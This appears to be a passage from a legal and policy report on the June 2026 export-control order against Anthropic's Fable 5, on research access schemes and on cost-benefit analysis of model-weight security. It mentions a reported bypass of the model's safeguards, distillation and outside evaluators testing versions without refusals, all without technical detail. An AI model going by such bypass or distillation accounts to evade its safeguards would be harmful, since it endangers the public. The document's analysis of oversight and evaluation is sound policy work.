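Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that access to Fable is not an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that BIS took the same view of cloud software in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked that power.

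Commerce could reply that a rival can copy much of a model by distillation, so selling access in effect gives away the technology. Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The EAR exclude object code from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. The comparison is persuasive, because if the possibility of copying were enough, nearly every advanced online service could become an export.

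Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory, under which a particular answer could be controlled technology if it contains information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. Harvard Law Review objects that the letter did not refer to individual answers or name any such item. The narrower theory would also have supported a narrower order, because if only certain answers are exports, the natural remedy is to make the company block those answers.

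The letter's other legal ground was a rule against helping military intelligence services in particular countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that this worry had some factual basis. But the rule does not justify requiring a licence for a Canadian accountant, and the firm calls the worldwide scope unprecedented.

The order had a stronger legal basis for covering Anthropic's foreign staff who handled the weights, since giving someone the weights probably is a release. Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic could have invoked the exclusion for published software. That argument seems weak, because the public could use Fable 5 but not obtain a copy.

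MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported Legion's wider objection that the order exceeded both the export control statute and the emergency powers statute. Legion also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. The order would probably have been vulnerable where it reached ordinary users, but the demanding standard for reviewing export controls makes the result hard to predict.

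### The order and its alternatives

The order would pass the legitimate-aim step of a proportionality test. Keeping strong hacking tools from hostile intelligence services is plainly a legitimate aim, although a court would have had to infer it from the provisions that Lutnick cited.

The order only narrowly passes the suitability test. Cutting off a model prevents its misuse, but Anthropic reported that all eight other models it tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and one of Anthropic's small models, could reproduce the most serious result in the Amazon report. If that is right, attackers could get everything the order removed from other models, and its benefit was guarding against a worse flaw that nobody had yet found. Anthropic had an interest in this finding, but Commerce could check it. Commerce's testing centre, CAISI, later examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic,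 agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The case for including Mythos 5 was weaker still, because only trusted organisations had it and it did not depend on Fable 5's safeguards.

The table applies the necessity method to the main alternatives.

| Alternative | Would it have protected as well? | Burden compared with the order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Licences only for countries in the rule on military intelligence | Partly, since spies can open accounts elsewhere | Much lighter for most foreign users |
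| Identity checks | Probably, but only after Anthropic had built them | Lighter, though every user loses some privacy |
| A fix with a deadline | Yes for the reported problem, not for unknown ones | Much lighter; the filter refuses some harmless requests |
| Exempting Anthropic's foreign staff | Yes | Lighter for the staff, the same for customers |
| A published rule for all similar models | Yes, and for competitors' models too, but officials need time to write it | Wider, but predictable and equal |

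The lack of a staff exemption is the order's clearest failure of necessity. The order was meant to keep attackers from bypassing the safeguards on a public product, and barring Anthropic's own engineers did nothing to prevent that. Rozenshtein warned that the order might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, put the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading laboratories at up to 70%, though some of them are citizens or permanent residents. Commerce could have exempted the staff on the first day, as it did for Mythos 5 two weeks later.

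Limiting the licence requirement to certain countries would mostly have added legal force to an existing ban, because Anthropic's own terms already excluded customers in China and Russia. Chinese users can also hide behind resellers in other countries. Officials could therefore reasonably doubt that a country rule was enough for the first few days.

Identity checks would have resolved that doubt, but they take time to build. With notice, Anthropic might have kept verified American users connected while it built checks for everyone else. The government could say that it never ordered a shutdown for Americans, but a regulator has to count the effects it can foresee. An order that takes effect within 90 minutes leaves little time to sort users by nationality.

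The best alternative was a fix with a deadline. Anthropic could probably have set its existing filter to refuse nearly all security questions while it trained the better one, though this would have inconvenienced programmers somewhat. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes a scale of remedies along these lines. A narrow flaw would lead to a repair and monitoring, a moderate one to narrower access and more logging, and a serious one to temporary restrictions. Only an acute threat would justify an emergency order. Officials would check the claim within 72 hours and have to give written reasons within 30 days, or the order would lapse.

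Rasser's 72-hour alternative was available in June, at least informally. Although CAISI had about 30 staff, it had already carried out more than 40 evaluations and had a testing agreement with Anthropic, and checking one reported flaw is much less work than evaluating a whole model.

A published rule can also be issued quickly. BIS has a temporary category, 0Y521, for items it has not yet classified, and Mayer Brown proposes using it to set a common threshold for models of concern. In January 2020 BIS used the category for software that analyses satellite images with neural networks. That rule took effect on publication, exempted Canada and invited comments afterwards. A similar rule would not have helped on the evening of 12 June, but it could have replaced the letter within weeks. Instead, the government restored access through private letters. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank,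 pointed out that these left no public standard for what had triggered the action or resolved it. The later federal framework is also unpublished.

The burden was heavy even for a short order. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and Legion told the court that losing it was eroding the company's viability. Security leaders complained in a letter, quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, that the order had taken the best models away from defenders. Graylin and Rosenwasser add a loss of trust abroad, and they regard the Chinese company Z.ai's release of its open model GLM-5.2 the next day as a response to the order. Z.ai almost certainly built the model before the order, which therefore probably affected only how the company advertised it. But the order gave foreign customers a new reason to prefer a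 model that Washington cannot switch off.

### The best case for each side

The government's strongest argument is about what officials knew on 12 June. Anthropic described the underlying model as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. A credible company had reported that the safeguards on the model's public version did not fully hold. If the report had been the first sign of a general failure, every hour of delay could have given more people that ability, and nobody could have taken back what attackers had learned. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, a commentary by the export lawyer Loveless, describes the order as the conservative choice, which stops the export first and settles the technical merits later. If Sacks's account is accurate, the government had also tried a milder measure first.

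Anthropic's strongest argument is that the reported flaw added almost nothing to what attackers could already do. The company had warned at launch that some bypasses were inevitable, so if one narrow bypass justified withdrawal, every public model would be unlawful. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) likewise calls perfect security unattainable and argues for layers of safeguards, monitoring and checks on users. The government also reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities, though this complaint about unequal treatment lost some force on 26 June, when OpenAI limited the release of its next model at the government's request.

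The dispute depends partly on facts that only a few people know, especially whether officials really offered Anthropic a chance to fix the problem and how much time they gave it, but the necessity test does not require settling all of them. Even on the government's account, an emergency can justify a stop of a few days while testers check the report. After that, unless officials had evidence of a wider failure, they could have replaced the stop with a repair, access for verified users and an exemption for staff. A short order with an end date might have passed the test, but the actual order should have failed because it had no end date, gave no reasons and did not exempt the company's own engineers.

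### The same letter sent to a university

Suppose Commerce sent the university consortium in Case B a letter with the same wording. Its 40 foreign doctoral students, except any who are permanent residents or refugees, would need individual licences before they could work with the weights. Under an ordinary listed control, the need for a licence would depend on each student's country. If the control covered the home countries of six students, only those six would have to apply. The letter would keep all 40, including the Canadians, from working with the weights until Commerce decided each application. Doctoral funding often lasts only three to five years, so even a few months' wait would set students back.

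The students would also have a weaker legal argument than Fable 5's customers, because they handle the weights and a court would probably treat that as a release of technology. Their best defence would be the exclusion for fundamental research. If the consortium intends to publish the weights and has accepted no restrictions on doing so, the weights fall outside the EAR and the letter has no force. If an industrial sponsor may veto publication, the exclusion does not apply and all 40 students would need licences.

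A university should therefore read its sponsorship contracts before considering export law. But the exclusion is a poor guide to danger, because it depends on the intention to publish, not on what a model can do. It covers the consortium's weak model, but it would also cover a university model that could help someone make a pathogen, as long as the researchers planned to put it online.

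## Keeping research possible: exemptions and controlled access

A security mandate can reduce research without prohibiting any of it. Scientists may spend grant money on locks and paperwork, drop a foreign partner because clearance takes too long, or move to another topic. The best-studied example is American research on dangerous pathogens, which Congress put under much stricter rules after the 2001 anthrax letters.

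### Papers per million dollars

The pathogen rules began with a fraud in 1995, when Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria on faked letterhead for a laboratory at his home address. No law prohibited him from having the bacteria, and he pleaded guilty only to wire fraud. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) describes the response, which Morse helped design. A 1996 law made laboratories register before shipping or receiving listed pathogens, but told officials to keep the pathogens available for legitimate research. Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 barred some groups, such as people convicted of serious crimes, from access to the pathogens and required a federal background check for everyone with access.

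In 2010 Beatrice Dias and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published a study of how the later laws affected research. They counted papers on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus before and after 2002, leaving out those the laws would not affect, such as review articles. They then compared the totals with US research funding. As a control they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that the laws do not cover.

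| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Dias and colleagues concluded that research on the regulated pathogens had become two to five times as expensive. But research on the unregulated bacterium also became more expensive, and dividing by that increase leaves a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola.

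Even the smaller factors are not all due to the laws. Morse points out that the study did not account for the kind of research funded, the rising price of laboratory animals, or the cost of animal studies in high-containment laboratories. Universities had also begun to charge more of their scientists' salaries to grants. Funding for this research rose sharply after 2001, and new money may go into buildings and staff years before it produces papers. The same laws covered both pathogens, but the cost of anthrax research rose far more, so something besides the laws probably contributed.

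CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act* (2010) reports that several feared harms did not occur. There was no mass exodus of American scientists, research did not become concentrated in a few gatekeeper institutions, and the number of papers published each year rose. But many of the new scientists who entered the field did not stay, and international collaboration on anthrax declined. Scientists said in interviews that restrictions on moving organisms had made joint work slow and tedious.

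In a later survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of investigators agreed that these pathogens should be regulated, and they rated the background check as the most effective part of the rules. Scientists objected less often to the checks than to having the same controls for every listed pathogen, however dangerous. In 2010 a presidential order required officials to identify the most dangerous pathogens, and a federal panel chose 13 for stricter security. AI regulators can avoid the mistake of uniform controls by reserving their strictest requirements for models and data that add to a danger.

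### What universities pay

COGR's *Research Security and the Cost of Compliance* (2022) estimates the cost of a different kind of rule, which requires researchers to disclose their outside funding and foreign appointments. COGR, an association of American research universities, surveyed 26 institutions. The 22 larger ones expected to spend an average of about $444,000 in the first year, and the four smaller ones about $100,000. These figures include projections, the institutions volunteered to take part, and COGR wants the government to pay. The figures also cover forms, staff and training more than computer security.

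Small universities probably carry the heavier burden. For a university that receives $15 million a year in federal research money, $100,000 is about 0.7% of that funding, while $444,000 is about 0.04% for one that receives $1 billion. Universities pay most of the new costs from their own budgets because the federal government caps the administrative costs they can recover from grants.

Any new security duty would also add to researchers' already heavy administrative workload. FABBS's *NASEM Calls for Simplified Federal Research Regulations and Policies* (2025) reports an estimate that they spend more than 40% of their federally funded research time on regulatory and administrative work. That figure covers everything from grant reports to animal care, so it does not measure the time spent on security alone.

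### The NIH rule on genomic data

A closer parallel to a security mandate is the access policy of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which holds large collections of human genomes. Scientists who want individual records must submit a request and accept terms of use, and NIH decides whether to grant access. Since 25 January 2025 they must also attest that the computers holding the data meet NIST SP 800-171, a federal standard for protecting sensitive but unclassified information outside government systems. The University of Maryland, Baltimore tells its researchers that the requirement applies to every new or renewed agreement, whether or not NIH funds the user. The National Cancer Institute, part of NIH, says the requirement also covers outside IT suppliers and cloud providers.

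COGR's *Summary of Recent Significant Updates to the NIH Genomic Data Sharing Policy* (2024) describes the standard as much stricter than the previous guidance and expensive to adopt. NIH refused to postpone the deadline but allowed institutions to deviate from parts of the standard if they had done what they could, identified the gaps and written a plan to close them.

Without this option to deviate, many universities would probably have had to give up the NIH genomes or make a false attestation. EDUCAUSE (2025), an association for university IT staff, polled its members in March 2025 and received 121 responses. Depending on the type of data, only 8–13% said their institution complied with SP 800-171. The main obstacles were too few staff (76%), competing priorities (70%) and too little money (66%). The poll lasted two days, relied on people who chose to answer, and did not ask separately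 about the systems that hold NIH genomes.

The US Defense Department has had similar trouble with the standard. It had planned to require outside certification under SP 800-171 from November 2026, but in July it suspended the deadline and set up a task force to reduce the burden. In response, EDUCAUSE (2026) argued that the documentation diverts university resources from security to compliance. EDUCAUSE represents universities, which bear the cost, but the department's decision to review the burden gives the complaint some weight.

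NIH's option to deviate is sensible, but a milder measure could protect the genomes better. Researchers could analyse the records inside one well-guarded system, so hundreds of universities would not each need to secure a copy.

### Exempting research as a category

An exemption releases a whole category of work from a duty, so nobody has to apply for permission. The EU AI Act has two relevant exemptions. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems developed and used solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a model or system goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions.

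These exemptions are too wide because they depend on a model's purpose and stage of development, not on how dangerous it is. A stolen model trained only for virology could help novices towards a biological weapon as much as the one in Case A, yet Article 2(6) would appear to exempt the laboratory that trained it from the Act's cybersecurity duty. A company could also invoke Article 2(8) for a model still in training, even though partly trained weights are worth stealing. The EU code of practice, by Samwald and colleagues, covers this gap for its signatories by applying security duties from development onwards, but signing is voluntary.

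The exemptions are also too narrow, because they help people who build research models but not people who study commercial ones. Neither article helps an outside team that wants to test the model in Case A, because the company built that model to sell and decides who may use it.

Article 89 of the GDPR lets national laws limit some of people's rights over their data, such as the right to object, where those rights would seriously impair research. In return, researchers must apply safeguards such as collecting no more data than they need and replacing names with codes. The preamble's broad interpretation of research includes privately funded work, so a company developing a diagnostic product might qualify. That breadth matters less than it would under the AI Act because Article 89 does not remove the duty to secure the data, so the laboratory in Case C would still have to protect its 5,000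 genomes. The article also does not entitle researchers to obtain data from an unwilling hospital or company.

An exemption works best when it depends on how dangerous the asset is. Case B's model should be exempt from weight security requirements because it adds nothing to what people can already download, and the exemption should apply even if a company had built it. The US exclusion for fundamental research depends instead on the intention to publish.

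The US National Academies' report *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* (2025) recommends matching the strictness of research rules to risk. It cites the ethics review of studies on people, where some studies are exempt, some get an expedited review, and the rest go to the full board. Security duties could work the same way. A researcher using a harmless dataset would need no approval, one using patient records would get a quick check, and only a researcher using a dangerous model with its refusals removed would need full vetting.

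### How controlled access works

Controlled access releases particular people, for a particular project, under conditions. The UK's Office for National Statistics developed a widely used way of setting those conditions, known as the Five Safes, for researchers who need confidential records about people and businesses. Officials ask five questions:

| Condition | Question | Example for a study of tax records |
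| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe projects | Is this an appropriate use of the data? | The study could improve tax policy |
| Safe people | Can the researchers be trusted to follow the rules? | They have completed training and signed an agreement |
| Safe settings | Does the place of work prevent misuse? | They use a system that blocks downloads |
| Safe data | How much could the data reveal? | Codes replace names |
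| Safe outputs | Could the published results expose anyone? | Staff remove figures that describe only a few taxpayers |

Officials consider the answers together, so strictness on one point can make up for weakness on another. For example, they may accept detailed records in a locked-down system, or allow a heavily anonymised file on a public website. This suits the necessity test because officials can choose, from several ways to reach the same level of protection, the one that burdens researchers least.

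The EU's Digital Services Act adds something that the Five Safes lack, which is a way to obtain data from a company that would rather not share them. Article 40 entitles vetted researchers to data from the largest online platforms and search engines if they are studying systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content. A delegated act, which sets out the details, has applied since 29 October 2025. The process has five steps:

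1. The researchers apply through an online portal to the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base. They can also go through their own country's regulator, which makes a first assessment.
2. The regulator checks that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, can keep the data secure, and need what they ask for. They must also promise to publish their results free of charge.
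3. The regulator has 80 working days to decide whether to send the platform a formal request.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, and only because it does not have the data or because access would seriously endanger security or confidential information. It has to propose an alternative, and the regulator decides.
5. The regulator ends the access if the researchers stop meeting the conditions.

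The main strength of this process is the regulator's role, which prevents a platform from rejecting researchers just because it expects criticism. The weakness is that approval can take 80 working days. That is 16 weeks, or 112 days, which is longer than the 93-day lag Raschka found between open-weight and closed models in December 2026. A team that applied on the day of a model's release might get access only after others could download an equivalent one. It would be better to vet researchers in advance and check only the project when a new model appears.

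In December 2025, NIH (2025) proposed four minimum conditions for a data collection to count as controlled-access: someone must review each request beforehand, confirm the applicant's identity, restrict sharing with the countries of concern listed in the bulk data rule, and apply a security standard such as SP 800-171. A website that only asks users to register would not qualify. NIH already bars institutions located in those countries from its controlled collections, but because the rule depends on the institution's location, it does not bar a foreign student at an American university.

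AI developers run their own controlled-access schemes. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos 5 was one. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026, lets individual security specialists verify their identity and companies apply for access for whole teams. In 2025, OpenAI announced a programme that gives vetted life-science users a less restricted model.

These programmes mainly serve people who want to use a model as a tool, and a company has a commercial reason to admit them. It has less reason to admit a scientist who hopes to show that its safeguards fail. No regulator hears complaints about the programmes, and a government can shut them down, as the June 2026 order did to Mythos 5 for two weeks.

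Vetting that requires a university post excludes many independent security researchers, and vetting that requires an expensive computer system excludes small colleges. Vetting can also admit people who later misuse their access, because a trustworthy past does not guarantee good conduct. Investigators of the 2001 anthrax letters concluded that the spores probably came from a US government laboratory, where staff had legitimate access. Any scheme for dangerous models or data therefore needs to supervise people after admitting them, as well as vet them first.

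### Outside evaluators under the EU code

The code of practice gives outside evaluators two kinds of access. Before release, Appendix 3.5 tells a developer to have qualified independent evaluators test the model for systemic risks. Appendix 3.4 sets out what the evaluators should receive:

- the version with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, the model's internal calculations and written reasoning;
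- relevant information about the training data and earlier test results;
- enough time, for which the code gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum in most cases;
- enough computing power and engineering help, partly so that a refusal or a software bug does not make the model look weaker than it is.

Measure 3.5 requires developers to give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to a model after its release. The evaluators should be able to test the most capable version on the market, see its reasoning where available, and use the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer can provide this access through its servers, on its premises, on hardware it supplies, or by publishing the weights. Evaluators can therefore study a dangerous model without holding a copy.

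The code also bars developers from taking legal or technical action against evaluators, such as suing them or closing their accounts, for testing the model or publishing what they find. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, break data protection law, endanger the public or use their findings as threats. They must also follow the developer's procedure for reporting weaknesses, which may delay publication by at most 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. Six weeks is enough to repair many flaws, and the limit stops a company from blocking publication indefinitely. The developer may not train its models on the evaluators' questions and answers without permission.

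There are significant exceptions. Both duties lapse if the developer itself judges the model "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. The developer can also release a model without outside testing if a genuine early search finds no qualified evaluators, although it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The scheme concerns systemic risk, so a linguist or historian who wants to study the same model has no claim under it.

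### When developers choose their own critics

Under the code, the developer writes the criteria for admitting evaluators and assesses the applications. "Independent" evaluators must be financially and operationally independent of the company, but the company can still favor less critical ones. It could admit three cautious institutes, reject a team that embarrassed it last year, and argue that three is an adequate number. The rejected team would have no way to appeal under the code.

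Developers can fairly reply that they know their systems and would suffer if an evaluator leaked something dangerous. A company should be able to reject an applicant who cannot keep files secure, but it should not decide alone whether a critic is competent, because its interest in avoiding bad publicity is too strong.

One remedy is for the regulator or an accredited body, instead of the company, to decide who qualifies, as under the Digital Services Act. The company could still object on security grounds and propose a safer form of access. This needs trained staff, and the vetting body would have to share the blame if someone it approved caused harm. Those burdens are justified for models that could help to kill many people, but vetting every student who tests a chatbot with unusual questions would be wasteful.

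An appeals process would be less burdensome. Developers would still make the first decision, but they would have to give written reasons, and an outside panel could overrule them. This works only if the panel is quick. A 30-day appeal uses up about a third of a 93-day lead, so the evaluator should have provisional access to the ordinary version during the appeal.

Researchers who never apply to a programme need a third remedy. In 2024 a group led by the AI researcher Shayne Longpre proposed that companies give good-faith safety research two safe harbours, a legal one to protect researchers from being sued and a technical one to protect them from losing their accounts. The group suggested that universities or non-profits could help decide who deserves the technical protection, and that suspended users should have a transparent way to appeal.

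A safe harbour is easy to grant and would help people who test public products, but it does not give them access to versions without safeguards. A company's promise not to sue also does not bind a public prosecutor or lift an export control. A statute could solve part of that problem by protecting research that follows published rules.

A regulator could create a safe harbour for research on public versions of models, an appeal process for restricted versions, and independent vetting only for models in the top capability tiers.

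### An outside biosecurity team in Case A

Suppose six scientists from a public health institute want to know how much more the closed model in Case A, with its refusals removed, would help novices than the best open-weight model does. The findings would be useful to the company but might also be unwelcome.

The scientists need the model's answers but not its weights, so they can use the version without refusals through the company's servers. This keeps SL3 protection in place and creates no new copy of the weights for a thief to steal. If they also want to examine the model's internal calculations, they should do that on the company's premises.

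An accredited body should vet the six scientists before they propose a particular study. It should contact the institute directly, because the Harris case showed that a letterhead proves little, and then check the scientists' records and expertise. It should not consider nationality. The body could then approve each new project in about ten working days, focusing on whether the study needs the version of the model without refusals.

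If 120 volunteer novices each asked 200 questions, the study would produce 24,000 answers, which someone could try to use for distillation. The novices should therefore work on harmless substitute tasks in a supervised room, without phones or accounts they could use at home. The scientists should analyse the answers on a system that blocks downloads.

Security staff need logs to notice misuse, but for tests before release the code forbids a developer to store or analyse evaluators' questions and answers without the evaluators' express permission. The accredited body could hold the logs instead. Automatic alarms would alert the company to a problem, and its staff could read the relevant part of the logs only with the body's agreement.

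When the study ends, the scientists could publish success rates and methods but leave out answers that would help someone build a weapon. The company would have 30 business days to comment and make repairs, and would have to convince the accredited body that any longer delay was necessary. Banning outside access completely would add little protection beyond this arrangement and would leave the regulator with only the company's own account of the danger.

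### Users of the dataset in Case C

The genomes and the virus measurements in Case C are already in separate files, so each group among the dataset's 200 users can have its own conditions.

| Users | Vetting | Approval | Place of work | What may leave the system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 180 for genomes | Identity and employer | One approval, renewed every two years | The laboratory's secured system, or their own if it meets the standard | Results that describe groups, not individuals |
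| 15 for virus measurements | Also a background check | Each project | The secured system only | Findings, without the raw measurements of the most dangerous variants |
| 5 for both | As for the virus measurements | Each project | A separate area that joins the files | Results that pass a privacy check and a biosecurity check |

The stricter rules for virus data follow the upper Biosecurity Data Levels.

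Letting the 180 genome users work inside the laboratory's system also saves money. Suppose they come from 30 universities, and bringing each university's computers up to standard would cost $100,000, or $3 million in total. A shared system costing $500,000 would save $2.5 million and leave one copy of the genomes to guard instead of 31. It would also keep the data open to universities that could not afford the upgrade.

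A team that wants to train a large model on the genomes may need more processors than the laboratory's shared system can offer. The team should be allowed to use its own computers if they meet the standard, or if it has a written plan, of the kind NIH accepts, for closing minor gaps. The laboratory would then have to trust the team's attestation, so it should inspect a sample of these sites each year.

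The laboratory's own scientists should not decide alone who gets access, because they may compete with the applicants to publish first. A committee with outside members could decide within 20 working days and give reasons for each refusal. A doctoral student from abroad who works at a university in the EU would go through the same checks as everyone else there. If a user logs in from outside the EU, the laboratory would need a legal basis for transferring data abroad, because EU data protection law treats remote viewing of the genomes as a transfer even though no file leaves the system.

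## Weighing the benefit against the burden when the risk is uncertain

A security duty can be suitable and necessary and still impose a burden greater than its benefit. In Case A, for example, SL4 protection might be the only way to push the risk of theft below a certain point, yet going below that point might not justify slowing the company's research. The balancing step deals with this problem. A regulator can estimate the benefit and the burden in money, or grade each as light, moderate or serious. Either way, the answer depends on how likely a theft is and what the thieves would do with the model, and nobody knows either with much confidence.

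### What a theft would have to cost

Cost-benefit analysis compares a measure's yearly cost with the expected loss it prevents, which is the reduction in the yearly chance of theft multiplied by the loss a theft would cause. The costs and chances of theft in this table are assumptions about Case A, chosen to show the method.

| Protection | Yearly chance of theft | Yearly cost | Loss per theft above which the step up pays | Same, if protection averts a quarter of the harm |
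| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic security | 10% | Starting point | | |
| SL3-type package | 2% | $60 million | $750 million | $3 billion |
| SL4-type package | 1% | $300 million, plus $200 million of slowed research | $44 billion | $176 billion |

The SL3-type package costs $60 million and cuts the chance of theft by eight percentage points, so it is worth the money if a theft would cost more than $750 million ($60 million / 0.08). The SL4-type package costs another $440 million a year and cuts the chance by only one more point, so the upgrade is worth the money only if a theft would cost more than $44 billion. The last column accounts for the likelihood that an equally helpful open-weight model will appear within months.

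Each security package has to be compared with the next less expensive one. Comparing the SL4-type package directly with basic security makes it look much easier to justify, because it then pays for itself if the harm at stake exceeds about $5.6 billion. But the SL3-type package already delivers eight of the nine points for 12% of the money.

If the regulator counts each death as a loss of $10 million and protection averts a quarter of the harm, the SL3-type package is worth its cost when a theft would cause more than 300 extra deaths on average. The step up to the SL4-type package is worth the added cost above 17,600 deaths. In the earlier example of ten groups trying to make a weapon, the model raised expected deaths by 200, which is too few to justify either. If the model also led ten more groups to try, the increase would be 500, which is enough to justify the SL3-type package. The result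 therefore depends on the number of groups, which the regulator has to guess.

The company's own losses from a theft also affect the balance. If a theft would cost the company $500 million in lost business, the SL3-type package saves it an expected $40 million a year. The net cost of the duty is then $20 million a year, and the public loss needed to justify it falls to a third of the figure in the table. If the lost business would exceed $750 million, the company would buy the package without any duty.

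A rule for a whole industry costs far more. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting of the EU code's security chapter said they had assumed the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 providers. They also cited estimates that hundreds of models would cross the compute threshold within a few years. If 100 models each needed the SL3-type package, the total cost would be $6 billion a year, and much of that would be spent protecting models that don't help anyone build a weapon. This is another reason to tie SL3 to a capability tier rather than a compute threshold.

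### Inputs that nobody has measured

The 10% chance of theft could be far too high or far too low. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) points out that a probability means little until someone specifies the event. Suppose hackers make 1,000 attempts a year on the company and each has one chance in 10,000 of succeeding. The company could truthfully report a risk of 0.01% per attempt, although the chance of at least one theft in the year is about 9.5%.

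Estimating the chance of a rare event is harder still. Suppose the company has recorded no theft in five years. A frequentist, who relies only on how often something has happened, would put the yearly risk at zero. A Bayesian who first assumes that every rate is equally likely, then updates on the five-year record, would put it at about 14%. A cautious regulator might use the highest rate still compatible with the record at 95% confidence, which is 45%.

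If the SL3-type package always removes four fifths of the risk, it is worth its cost when the potential loss exceeds about $525 million under the Bayesian estimate, or about $166 million under the cautious one. If the estimated risk is zero, the package is not worth its cost at any size of loss.

Gasiola and colleagues use the term "risk hacking" for choosing whichever interpretation gives the most convenient answer. A developer who uses the frequentist interpretation benefits from collecting little data. The three US state laws make this worse by requiring a report of stolen weights only if someone has been hurt. A regulator can also risk hack in the opposite direction by always using the upper bound.

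Gasiola and colleagues propose requiring estimates under several interpretations, which takes little effort and makes the choice of interpretation visible. The EU code, by Samwald and colleagues, is less demanding. It lets a developer express a risk as a word such as "moderate", as a matrix, or as ranges of probability and damage in euros. A regulator that intends to weigh the risk against a cost should ask for the ranges.

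The regulator knows more about the costs, since the company can get quotes for guards and hardware, but the $200 million for slowed research is uncertain. Without that cost, the step to SL4 would be worthwhile if a theft would cause a loss above $24 billion, instead of $44 billion. If the cost were $600 million, the break-even loss would be $84 billion. Studies of pathogen research give only a rough idea of how much security rules slow scientists down. Even so, the range of break-even losses is narrow compared with the range of possible losses, which runs from almost nothing, if the thieves never manage to use the model, to the cost of a pandemic.

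### Harms without a price

Some harms are hard to value in money. When the European Commission assessed the impact of its AI Act proposal, it concluded that it could not express the effect on fundamental rights in money. Courts sometimes put a figure on such harms. Gasiola and colleagues cite a case in which an EU court ordered the Commission to pay a man €400 for unlawfully transferring his personal data to a third country.

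At that figure, a leak of all 5,000 patients' genomes in Case C would be valued at €2 million. Security that cut the yearly chance of a leak by eight percentage points would then avert only €160,000 a year in expected harm, so a system costing €200,000 would look excessive, even though Article 32 of the GDPR could well require it. The court was compensating one man for a minor data transfer, and a genome reveals far more. A regulator who needs a figure for Case C should therefore not take it from a damages award.

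Expected cost also doesn't distinguish a rare catastrophe from a smaller, more likely loss. A one-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe and a 10% chance of a $1 billion loss both have an expected cost of $100 million, but few legislators would treat them alike. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act takes a "severity-first" approach, in which the regulator first asks how bad the harm would be and considers its probability only if the harm is grave enough. For example, the Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with some exceptions, however likely a particular misuse may be.

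This order suits security mandates because an agency with few staff can set aside Case B immediately and spend its effort estimating probabilities for Case A. However, this order can overlook harms that are small individually but very common, such as fraud.

### Alexy's weight formula

In *On Balancing and Subsumption*, the German legal theorist Robert Alexy (2003) offers a way to weigh benefits against burdens without putting prices on them. His Law of Balancing holds that the more a measure damages one right or principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. He grades both the damage and the importance as light, moderate or serious, and gives the grades the numbers 1, 2 and 4.

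Two German cases show how the grading works. In the first, the Federal Constitutional Court considered a duty to print health warnings on tobacco a light burden on producers and the health risks of smoking serious, so it found the duty clearly justified. In the second, a lower court had ordered the satirical magazine *Titanic* to pay DM 12,000 in damages for calling a paraplegic army reserve officer a "born Murderer" and later a "cripple". The Constitutional Court regarded damages as a serious interference with free expression. It thought the first phrase, part of a running joke about surnames, harmed the officer moderately at most, so damages for it were disproportionate. It considered "cripple" a serious attack on his personality and allowed damages for that.

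The full formula also includes the abstract weight of each principle, meaning its importance apart from the case, and the reliability of the factual claims on each side:

(I₁ × W₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × W₂ × R₂)

Here the top line stands for the interest that the measure protects and the bottom line for the right that it restricts. I₁ is the harm to the protected interest if the state does nothing, I₂ is the interference with the right, W is abstract weight and R is reliability. Claims that are certain get a reliability of 1, plausible claims get 1/2, and claims that are merely not evidently false get 1/4. A result above 1 justifies the measure, and a result below 1 condemns it. (Alexy puts the restricted right on top, which inverts the result without changing the verdict.)

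When the result is exactly 1, the two sides are tied, and Alexy leaves the decision to the legislator. His example is the German ban on cannabis, which the constitutional court upheld although it considered the evidence behind the ban uncertain. If the danger to public health was serious (4) and the evidence plausible (1/2), the numerator is 2. A moderate (2) and certain (1) interference with liberty makes the denominator 2, so the result is 1.

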